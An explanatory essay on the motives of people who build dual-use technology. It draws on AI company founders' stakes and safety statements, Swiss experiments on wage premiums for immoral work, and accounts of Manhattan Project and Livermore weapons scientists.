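# Why people build dual-use technology, and how far to trust the motives they state

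## Dual-use technology, its builders and the question of motive

Dual-use technology is technology or research that serves both beneficial and harmful ends, classically civilian and military ones. Examples include nuclear reactors, face-matching software, machine-learning models and some ordinary chemicals. An article in The Conversation cites thiodiglycol, a common solvent that is occasionally found in cosmetics and is also used to make mustard gas. People who build dual-use technology often know, at least in outline, what else their work could do. They tend to justify building it by citing safety, duty or benefit, while their critics tend to say they do it for the money or because the problem is too interesting to leave alone. Outsiders have long asked how far to believe either account of weapons scientists' motives, and they now constantly ask the same about the companies that build artificial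 intelligence.

### What the term covers

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control, the law on what a firm may sell abroad, where it has its narrowest sense. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law portal, defines dual-use items as items, including software, "that can be used for both civil and military purposes". Elsewhere people use the term more loosely for anything with both good and bad uses. The two senses don't always match, because a civilian use can be bad and a military use can be good. Packet switching, the method of sending data on which the internet relies, began as a way for military installations to communicate in a nuclear war, and an article in The Conversation counts that as a good use.

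*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) uses a version of the looser definition in which the harmful use is "not intended by those who developed the technology in the first place". This makes the developers' innocence part of the definition. A definition shouldn't settle what developers intend, because some intend the harmful use, some intend both uses, and some have never asked themselves.

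Nuclear physics is the standard example. A reactor produces power, but as Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) point out, nuclear technology can also provide fissile material, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American study of international control, described the peaceful and military development of atomic energy as "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector would see the same work in either case for much of the way from raw material to finished product.

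Facial recognition is the clearest case in surveillance. North Dakota State University's guidance for researchers, *What is dual use technology or equipment?* (2024), lists it among dual-use items. Software that helps to find a missing child can also help a government to pick dissidents out of a crowd. The feared user is as likely to be a police force as an army, so distinguishing only between civil and military uses misses much of the danger. In Regulation 2021/821, the European Union (2021) partly addresses this by telling national authorities to consider the risk that buyers will use cyber-surveillance items for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. Exporters need a permit where that is likely.

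Hähnel's example from AI is a pattern-recognition algorithm that could identify and select military targets if built into a weapon, or identify cancer cells if adapted for medicine. Even work on making AI safe can have harmful uses. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment techniques, which make an AI system behave as people intend, work regardless of what those people intend. A censor could use the same techniques that stop a model from giving dangerous instructions.

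A builder's motive does not decide how others will use the result. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle in 1947 to defend Russia. It was later used in conflicts around the world, and he came to regret it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes how algorithms, datasets and expertise can move between disaster relief, policing, border control and war, and the person who wrote the first version may have no say in how it is used.

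The 1946 report gives part of the answer. When outsiders can't tell harmless projects from harmful ones, they rely on the builder's word. The report warned that if only a pledge separates a nation's power programme from a bomb programme, this "puts an enormous pressure upon national good faith", and neighbours begin to suspect that the nation will break its pledge. An AI company that promises to develop a dangerous technology carefully is asking the public for similar trust, and the public considers the company's motives when deciding whether to give it.

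### Four things that people run together

Suppose an engineer leaves a games studio to work on facial recognition. The new firm pays twice as much, and she would have stayed if the pay had been equal. But she sincerely believes she moved because the software finds missing children. When a friend objects to her new job, she gives another reason, that a less careful firm would build the software if hers did not. She adds that the software picks the wrong face less than once in a thousand searches.

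An argument about this engineer's "motives" could be about what moved her to act, what she believes moved her, what she tells others moved her, or whether her claims about the technology are true. Her friend can directly observe only what she tells others, which is her stated motive.

Any of these can differ from the others. She is lying if she tells her friend something she does not believe, but she may be honest and still be wrong about what moved her. Her friend might catch a lie by reading her private messages, but if she is sincerely mistaken, the messages would only repeat the mistake. The friend would learn more about what moved her by seeing what she does when the pay changes.

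An engineer's reported error rate may be accurate or false, whether she is greedy or devoted. To check it, somebody has to run the software on several thousand faces, and her salary has no bearing on the result.

### The kinds of motive

Pay is the motive that critics cite first. In technology companies it often includes equity, a share of ownership whose value rises and falls with the company's. Intellectual interest is the appeal of a problem regardless of its purpose, and people often cite it to explain why physicists stayed with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb. Career and standing cover promotion, reputation and the wish to work among the best people in a field. Another motive is duty, the belief that one's country needs the work, or the closely related fear that a worse rival will get there first. The last is the hope of benefiting others,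 such as patients, the economy or humanity at large.

Most people have several of these motives at once. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives more than one on the first page of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that he has worked on AI for twelve years because it could greatly improve human life, and that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago. He also writes that choosing not to build AI might just leave it to authoritarian powers, and that he wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially.

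A single offer can appeal to nearly every motive on the list. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* describes a graduate fellowship from the US Department of Defense, which has gone to more than 4,000 students. It brings money and ranks among the most prestigious awards of its kind. Applicants connect their own skills to a particular military interest, so a student may well get to work on physics she loves and feel she is serving her country. She may not know which of these motives brought her in.

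There may not be a single answer. The test for the engineer was to ask what she would have done at equal pay. But if the salary alone would have been enough to move her, and the missing children alone would have been enough too, she would still have gone with either one removed. It is then hard to see what it would mean to call one of them the real reason. The critic who says "money" and the friend who says "children" have each named a sufficient motive, and neither has shown that the other is wrong.

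### Builders who warn, and what they publish

The question of motive is especially sharp for AI because some of the people who warn most publicly about the technology also build it and own shares in the companies developing it. Amodei's essay called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. About six weeks after the essay appeared, Anthropic filed to go public. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, the filing shows that seven co-founders, including Amodei, each hold about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Each stake is worth some $14 billion at the price of the last private funding round, and about twice that at the $2 trillion valuation that Wall Street estimates suggest. The co-founders have promised to give most of this wealth away. The people who both own shares and worry about the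 technology include researchers as well as executives, since one of the seven, Chris Olah, leads the company's interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside AI models.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leaders' financial stakes vary more. Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman* (2026) puts the fortune of its president, Greg Brockman, at $25.5 billion. Most of it comes from a stake of just under 3% in the company, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, holds no direct shares, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), a Chinese account of the Forbes rich list. Altman still has a personal stake in OpenAI's success, because he runs the company and his reputation depends on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as leaving the founders largely in charge indefinitely, through a special class of share.

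Brockman's case also shows that even a private document may reveal little about motive. In August 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, he asked in his diary what would get him to a billion dollars. Elon Musk, an early funder, later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of persuading him to back a charity and then turning it into a business, and used the diary as evidence. Brockman testified that he had only hoped his effort would be worth something. Huxiu recounts that the jury rejected the suit because Musk had brought it too late. The diary entry shows that Brockman had thought about becoming rich, but not whether, or how much, that thought motivated him.

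Outsiders seldom have a diary to go on. What they mostly have is safety statements, which are public claims by an AI developer about the dangers of AI, its reasons for building it, or the precautions it will take. These take a few main forms:

- Warnings describe what could go wrong, as Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, does at length.
- Mission statements say what a company is for; Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation "dedicated to securing its benefits and mitigating its risks", the "its" being AI's.
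- Published safety policies set out in advance how a developer will test its models and what precautions it will take as they grow more capable.
- Proposals for limits ask the whole industry to accept a common restraint, as when Altman and Brockman urged AI labs to agree on how intelligent their systems may become, with safeguards before each step up, a plan that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported.

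One document often serves several of these purposes. That last proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, opens with the belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. To assess such a text, a reader first has to separate the kinds of claim it makes. Claims about danger are about the world, and other experts can examine them. Claims about the company's reasons are stated motives. Claims about future precautions are promises, which nobody can check until the time comes to keep them.

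The audience also matters. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's filing for investors mentions existential risk (a threat to the survival of humanity) only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". That is one commentator's reading, and much of any such filing is legal boilerplate. If he is right, though, the company gave investors a milder picture of the risks than its chief executive had given the public a few weeks earlier.

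### Believing everything and dismissing everything

One mistake is to believe every noble reason a builder offers. In the case of AI, that is not even possible. In an interview that ran in September 2026 as CBS News' *"For too long the industry lied" about AI risks*, Amodei accused his own industry of deceiving people. Either some of what AI companies told the public was false or his accusation is, so at least one person near the top of the industry has said something untrue about it in public, and a listener who believes everyone cannot tell who.

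The opposite mistake is to dismiss every claim from an interested party. Amodei writes that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the firms they should restrain). Even if any of these accusations is true, the danger might still be real. A financial interest can also bias a speaker in either direction. An owner of AI shares could exaggerate the risks to make the product look powerful or to bring in rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or could play the risks down to reassure customers and keep regulators away. Someone who knows only that the speaker owns shares can't tell which way to correct for it. Most of the people who have worked with a company's unreleased models are its own staff, many of them with equity, so ignoring interested parties would exclude much of the best-informed testimony.

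A critic can be hard on the builders without assuming they are insincere. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, and grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. He still objects to leaving the pace of AI to the industry, and especially to leaving it to the head of a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

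## How pay draws people into contested work, and which people it draws

The engineer who left the games studio for facial recognition doubled her pay. She may have earned more partly because the new firm was richer or because few people could do the job. Some of the raise may also have been what economists call a moral wage premium, the extra pay employers must offer for work widely seen as wrong because some people refuse to do it.

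In 1776 Adam Smith wrote that actors and opera singers earned exorbitant sums because the public looked down on their trades, and he expected their pay to fall if the public ever changed its mind. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, test this idea with Swiss wage records, two laboratory experiments and a survey. They also test whether people sort into different jobs according to their values or tastes, so that those who mind the work least are more likely to accept it. By "immoral work" they mean work that people generally perceive as immoral. They don't claim that the perception is right, or that everyone in such a job does harm.

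### The last worker sets the wage

In their model, a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θm ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, m is the perceived immorality of the work, and θ (theta) is how much the worker minds doing immoral work. The outside option, u, is what the worker would get by turning the job down. The product θm is the moral cost of the job to that worker, which is zero if nobody thinks the work is wrong or if the worker doesn't care.

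Suppose ten workers have θ of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Effort costs nothing, each could get 100 elsewhere, and m is 1. The least bothered worker will then accept 100, the next 110, and the most bothered 190. An employer who must pay everyone the same wage gets these results:

| Workers hired | Wage needed | Mean θ of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 |
| 5 | 140 | 20 |
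| 7 | 160 | 30 |
| 9 | 180 | 40 |
| 10 | 190 | 45 |

Hiring five people takes a wage of 140, which is 40 more than the employer would pay if the work had no stigma. The five have a mean θ of 20, compared with 45 for all ten. Only the fifth worker needs the whole premium. The worker with a θ of 0 would have taken the job for 100, so gains the full 40. Schneider and colleagues call this a perverse case, because the people who mind the work least profit when those who mind it most refuse it.

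In the table, better-paid staffs are more scrupulous, because employers have to pay more when they need more people. An employer who needs only one person can hire the one who doesn't care, and pays no premium. If the employer needs nine, it has to pay enough to win over people with real misgivings, and its staff ends up not very different from the population.

Different situations can also produce the same wage. If people come to see the work as twice as bad, so that m is 2, the employer must pay 180 to hire the same five people as before. An outsider who knows only that the job pays 180 can't tell whether the employer has hired nine people with a mean θ of 40 or five with a mean of 20.

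### Wages in Swiss industries

To test whether real wages follow this pattern, Schneider and colleagues needed a measure of m. Before looking at any wages, they picked twenty industries. They expected people to consider six of them immoral: gambling, banking, lending, tobacco manufacturing, tobacco wholesale, and the manufacture of weapons and ammunition. The other fourteen were for comparison. Then 177 students in Zurich rated each industry from very moral to very immoral, and the economists compared the ratings with hourly wages from the Swiss Labour Force Survey for 2010 to 2016.

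An industry rated one standard deviation worse (roughly the typical distance of an industry from the average) paid 14.8% more, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, education, experience, managerial duties, region and other factors.

The economists worried that their own choice of industries had biased the result, so they asked research assistants who didn't know the research question to list fifty industries. With that list, the premium was 7.4% with students as raters and 9.1% with 303 raters broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland. All three estimates are unlikely to be due to chance, but the margins are wide, and the estimate from the economists' own list could plausibly lie anywhere from 6.7% to 22.9%. The lower premiums with the assistants' list suggest that the economists' choice of industries did tilt the result toward their hypothesis.

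Weapons manufacture appears on both lists, but the premiums are averages over all the industries, so there is no separate figure for weapons. Wage records also can't rule out other explanations. Banks may pay well for talent that the survey doesn't measure, and meat processing, which is on the assistants' list of suspect industries, may pay more because many people would avoid the smell.

### Paying students to give bad advice

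In a laboratory, researchers can vary the morality of a job while holding everything else about it constant. In 2017 Schneider and colleagues brought 240 participants, mostly students, to a laboratory in Zurich and first tested how readily each would lie. Each participant saw the roll of a die on a screen and reported a number to someone else. The participant earned five Swiss francs plus one franc per point reported (a franc was worth about a dollar), so anyone who rolled less than six could gain by lying. If the other person believed a lie, that person earned nothing, and a donation to UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, shrank by the cost of treating one child for malaria. Sixty-six participants (the "liars", 27.5%) lied for gain. Nearly all of the other 174 (the "truth-tellers") told the truth throughout.

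The participants then competed for work, six at a time, over fifteen rounds. In each round they either named the lowest wage they would accept or stayed out. The job was to advise a stranger who would later choose among ten options. Nine paid the stranger a franc and funded a malaria treatment, while the tenth paid nothing and cancelled one. In 12 of the markets, the adviser had to recommend one of the good options. In the other 28, the adviser had to recommend the bad one, on a form stating that it would save the most children. After every round, a screen showed each worker's photograph, employment record and earnings to the rest of the group.

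In the honest markets, almost everyone offered to work, the liars and truth-tellers asked for similar pay, and the wage settled towards 2.90 francs. Wages in the dishonest markets averaged 2.58 francs higher. The gap grew over the rounds, even though those who refused to work could see others earning the money.

Liars offered to do the dishonest work 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for truth-tellers. Participants could ask for as much as 50 francs, so staying out was a strong refusal. Roughly a fifth of the truth-tellers stayed out of every round.

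In an average round of the dishonest markets, about 76% of liars had work, compared with 50% of truth-tellers, which is clear evidence of sorting. But truth-tellers still did most of the dishonest work because there were far more of them. If both groups made up the same share of every market, these rates imply that truth-tellers were about 63% of the people giving bad advice, compared with 72.5% of all participants.

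Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered this experiment three years after running it, in an entry also titled *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, so outsiders can't verify that they chose the analysis before seeing the results. They registered the next experiment in advance.

### When refusing changes nothing

A truth-teller who stayed out of the dishonest market may have wanted to protect the children, because an unfilled job meant one fewer stranger got bad advice, or he may just not have wanted to give that advice himself. Schneider and colleagues separated these motives in a second experiment, with 354 participants, in autumn 2023.

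This time a simulated worker took any job the participants refused, so four jobs got done in every round whatever anyone decided. This design made the replaceability argument true in this market. People who take contested jobs often make this argument, claiming that refusing a job changes nothing, or makes things worse, because someone else would do it.

The work concerned guns. In the harmful version, the worker chose a false statement to be shown to participants in a later survey, playing down gun deaths among American children. The worker also moved 0.60 francs per job from Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for looser gun laws, but could give up 0.20 francs of earnings to move only 0.40. The simulated worker always moved the full amount, so a participant who cared only about the outcome had a good reason to get hired and move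 less. In the beneficial version, the worker passed on a true statement and moved money the other way, and could give up 0.20 francs to move more of it. A third version had no moral content.

Truth-tellers were still less willing than liars to do the harmful job. They offered to do it 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for liars, and when they offered, they asked for an average of 1.98 francs, while liars asked for 1.13. Liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have the job. In the last five rounds the wage averaged 0.95 francs, nearly twice what the economists would expect from workers who cared only about money. One participant left the room and gave up substantial earnings, knowing this would have no effect on the donations.

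So at least part of the premium compensates people for being involved, rather than for the harm their involvement adds. Some may have minded being seen, since the screen again showed everyone's photograph. An engineer may be right that "someone else would build it", and colleagues who mind being involved more than she does may still stay away.

But even the truth-tellers were willing to do the harmful job four times out of five if the pay was high enough.

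In this market, dislike of doing harm changed wages, but the appeal of doing good did not. The beneficial version of the job paid about the same as the neutral one, and truth-tellers were no keener on it than liars.

### The people who took the harmful job

Schneider and colleagues found that workers in the harmful job gave up money to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the beneficial job gave up the same amount to increase the benefit only about 17% of the time. This contradicted their prediction that workers in the harmful job would do little to limit the harm, which one would expect if harmful industries attract the people who care least.

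Something about the harmful job itself seems to have made people more willing to pay for the better outcome. Greater kindness among the liars doesn't explain this, because across both kinds of job they paid 16% of the time, while truth-tellers paid 40% of the time.

The economists suggest three explanations, which they thought of after seeing the result. The harmful job paid better, so its workers could more easily afford the 0.20 francs. Giving up a little money may have been a cheap way to feel decent again. And workers in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done their share. The first explanation has some support, because the gap shrank from 17 points to about 10 once the economists allowed for wages, and a gap that small could be chance.

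The finding suggests that people's willingness to take a job is a poor guide to how they will behave in it, but it does little to defend harmful industries. In about two thirds of cases the workers moved the full amount, and even those who paid to move less still took money from the gun-safety group. They also gave up very little to do so, whereas an employee who objects to a product launch may be risking a career.

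### Which employers the students would consider

Several days before the first experiment, most of its participants filled in an online questionnaire. Before seeing any question about morality, they rated how willing they would be to work in each of 20 industries and for each of 26 well-known firms. Other people rated how immoral those employers were. They rated Marlboro and Monsanto the most immoral, and the Red Cross and UNICEF the least.

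Schneider and colleagues measured willingness to take a job on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates imply that moving from a neutral firm to a very immoral one would lower truth-tellers' willingness by 0.29 and liars' by 0.14. For industries, the drops would be 0.31 and 0.23. So liars also preferred respectable employers, but less strongly. These are the preferences of students, who may end up in quite different jobs. They are consistent with behaviour in the laboratory, though, where people who did more of the dishonest work were more willing to join disreputable industries.

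### Graduates and economists who accept less

In 1996 the economist Robert Frank studied the same trade-off from the other side, looking at how much pay recent Cornell University graduates gave up for work they could feel good about. Nyborg (2014), in *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?*, describes a version published in 2004, which combined the graduates' salaries, jobs and employers with university records of their courses and grades, and with a separate survey of how socially responsible the jobs and employers seemed. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in the more responsible jobs earned substantially less. Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, report that in Frank's 1996 analysis moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than sex or human capital, such as education and experience.

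Frank's study has the same weakness as the Swiss wage records, because a graduate may take a low-paid charity job after failing to get a better offer. Benedict and colleagues add that recent graduates have had little time to learn how much money they are willing to give up. They instead studied 440 business economists, many well into their careers, who had answered a salary survey in 1998. Those in for-profit sectors earned $105,475 on average, 38% more than the $76,515 average for those in universities, government, trade associations and non-profit research.

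Benedict and colleagues then corrected statistically for the fact that people choose their own sector, and the estimated gap roughly quadrupled, to almost 150%. An estimate that changes this much with one correction is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Also, 58 of the 84 economists in the sectors that students rated as most morally satisfying were academics, who may accept lower pay for other reasons, such as the freedom to publish or long summers. Both studies support the direction of the effect, but neither gives a figure that could safely be applied to another industry.

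### Employers who can pay less

An employer that people admire may be able to pay less. Nyborg points out that low pay can then deter people who care only about money, while those who value the employer's conduct may accept it. Economists have similarly argued that non-profit organisations pay their managers less than private firms do because lower pay attracts only people committed to the cause.

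Field experiments support the idea that people accept lower pay from employers they see as socially responsible. WFAE (2019), a North Carolina radio station, describes one in which the economists Hedblom, Hickman and List recruited people to analyse Google Street View pictures. A message about the firm's good works drew extra applicants, whom the firm would otherwise have needed a higher hourly wage to attract. The workers recruited this way also analysed more pictures and made fewer mistakes. In another experiment, reported by Columbia Business School, people submitted wage bids 44% lower for the same job after learning about the employer's social responsibility. The better performers were also willing to take less pay.

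These workers may not all be altruists. Vanessa Burbano, who ran the second experiment, thinks that selfish people respond too, because they expect an employer that treats the community well to treat its staff well. This might also explain why there was no discount in Zurich, where the employers were computer programs and workers had no reason to expect better treatment from them.

A good reputation is therefore worth money to an employer, whether or not the employer has earned it. Schneider and colleagues make this point about "greenwashing", and note that tobacco companies have run image campaigns aimed at recruits. AI companies' safety statements also reach job applicants. If a statement persuades applicants that the work is good, or less bad than they feared, the company can hire more people at a given wage. Sincere and cynical companies both have this reason to publish such statements.

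Critics can also affect recruitment, sometimes in ways they don't want. Suppose a campaign convinces the ten workers in the earlier example that the job is twice as bad, and the employer can't afford to pay more than 140. Only three of them will now accept, down from five, and the mean θ of those who accept falls from 20 to 10. The campaign has made the employer smaller, but it has also driven out the employees most likely to share the critics' concerns.

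### Pay at AI companies

Nobody in these studies rated AI development, so there is no measured m for it. There is some evidence that technology firms can lose recruits over ethics. Schneider and colleagues cite reports that Facebook struggled to hire top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' personal data.

The model depends on the pay people expect when they choose a job. Founders such as Greg Brockman have become billionaires through their shares, but those shares might have ended up worthless, and their later value mostly reflects how well the company did. That value is a better guide to what a founder would now lose by leaving than to what they expected to earn at the start.

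Employees' pay partly reflects how scarce their skills are, so this should be allowed for first. Suppose the ten workers have a rare skill, and each could earn 300 elsewhere instead of 100. Hiring five of them now takes a wage of 340 each. Any employer would have to pay them 300, so the moral premium is still 40, although 340 looks like an enormous reward for dubious work to someone used to wages of 100.

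People also disagree about whether building AI is wrong, but the simple model gives m the same value for everybody. Someone who accepts Dario Amodei's reasons for building it may see the job as morally attractive. Suppose the outside wage is 100 again, and the five workers with the strongest feelings (θ from 50 to 90) come to share Amodei's view, so m becomes −1 for them while everyone's θ stays the same. They will now accept less than 100, and the employer can hire all five, whose mean θ is 70, at a wage of 50. The employer now gets the five people who care most for much less than the original wage of 140, which drew the five who cared least.

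The example probably makes the discount look too easy to get, since the Zurich truth-tellers showed that they were not especially eager to do beneficial work. It also assumes that the five are right that they are doing good, or at least that they sincerely believe it. Someone who wants the job for other reasons has some incentive to come to believe the same thing.

An AI company is likely to employ both people who believe in its mission and people who don't give it much thought. If competition for rare skills sets the pay, both groups will earn far more than it would have taken to recruit them. High pay therefore doesn't show that the staff care less about harm. But it does remove the filter that Nyborg describes, in which a person's willingness to accept a low wage at an admired organisation is some evidence that they care about its work.

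We could learn more from the choices of people with several offers. If an engineer turns down an extra $200,000 a year from a developer she considers reckless, that suggests she strongly prefers her present job, but it's still unclear how much of that preference is moral. She may be refusing because she thinks the other company is dangerous, or because she is in the middle of a problem she can't bear to leave.

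## How an absorbing technical problem keeps people at work

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up. He asked to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory designing the American bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Many of his colleagues had also been motivated mainly by fear of Germany, and Rotblat wanted to know why they stayed.

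### What Rotblat's colleagues told him

In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), part of which an American nuclear museum has put online as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat reported why other scientists stayed on the project. The most common reason was scientific curiosity, "the strong urge to find out" whether the calculations were right. These scientists thought they should enter the debate about using the bomb only after the first test. Others meant to wait until the war ended, because they accepted that the bomb would save many American lives if it ended the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would damage their careers.

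Rotblat describes all of these people as scientists with a social conscience, and says they were a minority. In his view, most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

Rotblat's account is one man's recollection, published forty years later. Security officers forbade him to discuss the subject once he had said he was leaving, so his evidence comes from conversations before then or much later, when his colleagues knew about Hiroshima and had had time to settle on an explanation. He gives no numbers. He also relies on the motives physicists stated, and they may have found it easier to admit to curiosity than to worrying about promotion, so fear for careers may have been more common than his ranking suggests. His verdict on the majority is weaker still, because people in a secret military laboratory may have scruples they don't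 mention.

Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos had a false official explanation. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief there produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was going. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A colleague who asked why he had left would not have learned that anyone had resigned over the purpose of the work.

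Even Rotblat took most of a year to leave. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. This shocked Rotblat, who had also begun to doubt that Germany could build a bomb first, since the Americans were taking so long. In remarks quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. That was a serious reason, since even a small chance of a Nazi bomb mattered a great deal. But even someone as scrupulous as Rotblat kept working after his reason for being there had weakened. In 1985 he wrote that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently another time.

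### "Technically sweet"

The best-known description of the pull Rotblat's colleagues felt comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. He gave it in April 1954, while testifying at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. One allegation was that he had held back work on the hydrogen bomb, a weapon far more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. His testimony is in Polenberg's edition of the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

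In October 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists who advised the government against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought the bomb had a better than even chance of working, and objected because they didn't want it to exist. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer signed a milder statement expressing hope that American restraint would set an example. By 1951 Edward Teller and others had found a much better design, and Oppenheimer no longer opposed the work.

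Oppenheimer explained the change to the board by saying that people who see something "technically sweet" "go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only after they have had their technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb. Three days later the board's chairman, Gordon Gray, asked whether his concern had grown as the weapon became more feasible. Oppenheimer said the opposite was true. The 1951 programme, he said, was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", and the only problem left was what to do with the weapon once they had it. By his account, the committee never mentioned the moral objections in its reports again.

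Oppenheimer's remark may partly be a confession that a beautiful design overrode his conscience. But he also called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, and said this had made it possible to argue that nobody should want the weapon even if they could have it. So the committee took its moral stand when doing so meant giving up little as scientists, because nobody had yet offered its members a design they would have loved to work on.

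A good design also gave a strategic reason to build the weapon, one that someone with no interest in physics could accept. If American physicists could see how to build it, Soviet physicists probably could too. Oppenheimer testified that if his committee had known what was learned later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the hydrogen bomb from the enemy, and should have recommended going ahead at full speed.

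Oppenheimer was also trying to keep his security clearance, which he eventually lost. The government suspected him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb, so it helped his defence to say that his doubts about building it had ended as soon as somebody showed him how. That incentive doesn't so easily explain his remark about the atomic bomb, which nobody accused him of delaying. Hans Bethe, another leading Los Alamos physicist, agreed with him about the atomic bomb, telling the same hearing that they had started to think about the moral implications only when it fell on Japan.

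### How Feynman stopped thinking about it

Richard Feynman was a graduate student at Princeton when the physicist Robert Wilson told him about a secret project to separate uranium for a bomb. Feynman refused to join. In his 1975 talk *Los Alamos From Below*, he said he went back to his thesis for about three minutes, then began pacing the floor and thinking about Hitler having an atomic bomb. He went to Wilson's meeting at three o'clock, and by four he had a desk and was calculating whether the method would work.

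At Los Alamos, Feynman met people whose papers he had read. Bethe needed someone to argue with, and most of the other senior physicists were away, so he tried out his ideas on Feynman, who told him he was crazy. They also raced each other at mental arithmetic. Niels Bohr, whom even the famous physicists revered, sought Feynman out because only Feynman would tell him when an idea was bad. Feynman called meeting these men one of the great experiences of his life.

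A fascinating problem could even distract people from building the bomb. Stanley Frankel had worked out how to use IBM business machines for the laboratory's calculations, but he became so absorbed in them that he stopped supervising his staff. He spent his time getting one machine to print a table of arctangents, although the laboratory already had such tables. Feynman called this "the computer disease" and said anyone who worked with computers would recognise it.

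When Feynman took over the group at Los Alamos, its young soldiers had been punching numbers into cards without knowing what the numbers meant. He got permission to tell them, and they were thrilled to learn that their work was part of the war. They began to invent better methods and to work at night without supervision. The group solved nine problems in three months, after solving only three in the previous nine. Feynman credits the explanation, though the group also had a new boss and had started to run several problems at once. If he is even partly right, interest in the puzzle was not enough for these soldiers, and they worked much harder because they knew its purpose.

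After the first test, in July 1945, Los Alamos celebrated. Feynman sat on the end of a jeep beating drums, while Wilson moped and told him that they had made a terrible thing. Feynman answered that Wilson had got him into it. He later said that they had started for a good reason, but then the work had become a pleasure and an excitement, and "you stop thinking, you know; you just stop." In an interview for Web of Stories, a later colleague at the computer company Thinking Machines recalls Feynman saying that they were so caught up in the technical wonder of the work that they didn't notice Germany's surrender had removed their original reason for doing it.

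Feynman and Rotblat had joined for the same reason, but only Rotblat kept checking whether it still held. If someone had asked Feynman in the summer of 1945 why he was building the bomb, he might well have said "Germany" without lying, because that was why he had begun. A stated motive can accurately explain why someone took a job but be a poor explanation of why they are still in it.

Absorption may not be the whole explanation even for Feynman. The mathematician John von Neumann told him on their Sunday walks that he didn't have to be responsible for the world he was in, and Feynman says he took the advice and was happier for it. There was also a war on, and the physicist Jerrold Zacharias testified at Oppenheimer's hearing that people don't have time for questions of morality when they are trying to think how to fight. A weapons laboratory in peacetime gives a better idea of how well the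 work itself keeps people at it without that pressure.

### Bomb designers in peacetime

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved in 1987 to Livermore, California, home of one of the two American laboratories that design them. He shared houses with laboratory staff, went to their churches and bars, and ate in the cafeteria. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he found interviewees by asking each one to refer him to others. They may not have been typical, because they were all willing to talk and were recruited through people they knew.

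The designers had come to the laboratory in different ways. One had escaped from North Korea as a young man, learned physics in the United States and wanted to fight communism. Another had protested against the Vietnam War in graduate school, then finished his degree when jobs for physicists were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, whereas nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war. Recruitment could also be casual. A physicist writing in Inference recalls that in 1954, when he was finishing his doctorate at Harvard and hadn't thought much about what to do next, an assistant professor passed his name to Teller, who had co-founded Livermore. He understood why Teller had started the laboratory only after meeting him.

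MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that weapons scientists at Livermore could pursue science fairly freely, with plenty of money behind them. Universities paid badly and would have made them write constant grant proposals and fight for tenure, and companies would have restricted what they could study. One scientist Gusterson studied called the laboratory "the ultimate toy shop", according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), a review of the book based on his fieldwork.

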